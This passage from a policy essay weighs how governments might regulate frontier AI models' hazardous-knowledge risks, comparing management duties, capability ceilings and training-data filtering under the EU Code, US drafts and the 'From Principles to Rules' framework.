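A management duty has the clearest advantage with dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. Suppose a country's capability ceiling covers only viruses, and a developer there discovers in testing that its model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins. The model complies with the ceiling, and filtering out virology papers would not have helped. Under the European Code, the developer would have to assess and address the danger, because its duty covers any systemic risk it identifies. Filtering mandates and capability ceilings include no such duty, so either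 would work better combined with one.

Coglianese and Crum's argument is weaker as a reason to have no fixed rules. AI has many uses, but few companies build the most advanced models. The drafters of Europe's safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 developers. A regulator could examine each one closely, which was never possible with German bank loans or New Zealand houses. Coglianese and Crum also leave room for some targeted rules.

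Rules also need someone to enforce them, and a team of 36 would struggle to make every major developer take its planning seriously. In the United States, officials with relevant expertise may never review a published framework.

### Who sets the standard

The main objection is that companies end up writing the standard they have to meet. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The coalition also wants compulsory independent audits and the right for states to go further than Congress. Its reasons are that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

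Management rules can also encourage vagueness. If a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write one that is hard to break. A promise to "respond appropriately to severe risks" is probably impossible to violate, unlike a promise to withhold any model that scores above 30% on a named test. The undefined terms that Stelling and colleagues found in company policies are consistent with this concern, although many of those policies were voluntary at the time and the companies had other reasons to be vague.

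Defenders reply that the European Code already forbids the emptiest frameworks by requiring measurable tiers and testing that matches the best current methods. Signatories must also keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, so investigators could see after an accident what the company knew. Defenders add that publishing frameworks lets outsiders compare them, as Stelling and colleagues did.

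These replies are more convincing for Europe than for the American laws, which require much less detail. Even in Europe, a measurable standard can still be too lenient, as the German banks' default estimates showed.

Independent audits, which nearly everyone in this debate supports, do not fully answer the objection. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own plan can confirm that the company followed the plan, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the plan was good enough. It also matters who chooses the auditor. New Zealand let developers choose who would approve their buildings, and the White House accord lets AI companies hire their own auditors.

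The critics are right about the incentives, but in their letter they leave others to do the hardest work, which is deciding what score is dangerous. If a government agency made that decision instead of a company, its officials would face the same disagreements among experts and the same imperfect tests. But they would have no product to sell, which is a real advantage when someone has to set a threshold on unclear evidence.

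### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* suggests how governments can start regulating before anyone can write good detailed rules. It describes a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules, such as a required test protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give firms more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as practice matures.

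The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and the paper accepts that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. Not all of them apply equally well to hazardous knowledge in late 2026:

| Assumption | How well it holds for hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Well. Experts still disagree about which score is dangerous |
| Many safety practices are new | Well for tests of dangerous ability, less well for filtering, which several developers say they already use |
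| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Partly. A nonprofit research group and a government institute led the most detailed filtering study |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Well, and more so if a high score could block a release |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Less well in Europe since August, because the AI Office can now demand both documents and access |
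| Regulators are better at judging company practice than at writing detailed rules | Probably well for capability limits, less clearly for a filter that an agency could test and publish |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Well for the largest companies, poorly for small developers of open-weight models |

On these assumptions, filtering is closer to being ready for a specific rule than a capability limit is. This fits the paper's advice that some requirements could be rules from the beginning and that different requirements can become specific at different times. The case is not overwhelming, because developers know how to run a filter cheaply but have much less experience proving to an outsider that it worked.

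Europe has roughly followed this path so far. The Act states broad duties, the Code adds detail, and GovAI, where several of the paper's contributors worked, now wants standard reports and named responses. The process could stall between stages, because companies that have built their procedures around their own frameworks will have reasons to resist a common rule, and an understaffed agency may not be able to write one. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years is a long time for models that change every few months, but a fixed date would at least force the Commission to decide whether a principle is ready to become a rule.

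The American drafts could make that move harder. States have often acted while Congress was deadlocked. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. If Congress adopted the draft's three-year override of state laws, a state that became convinced filtering worked would have to wait for Congress to require it.
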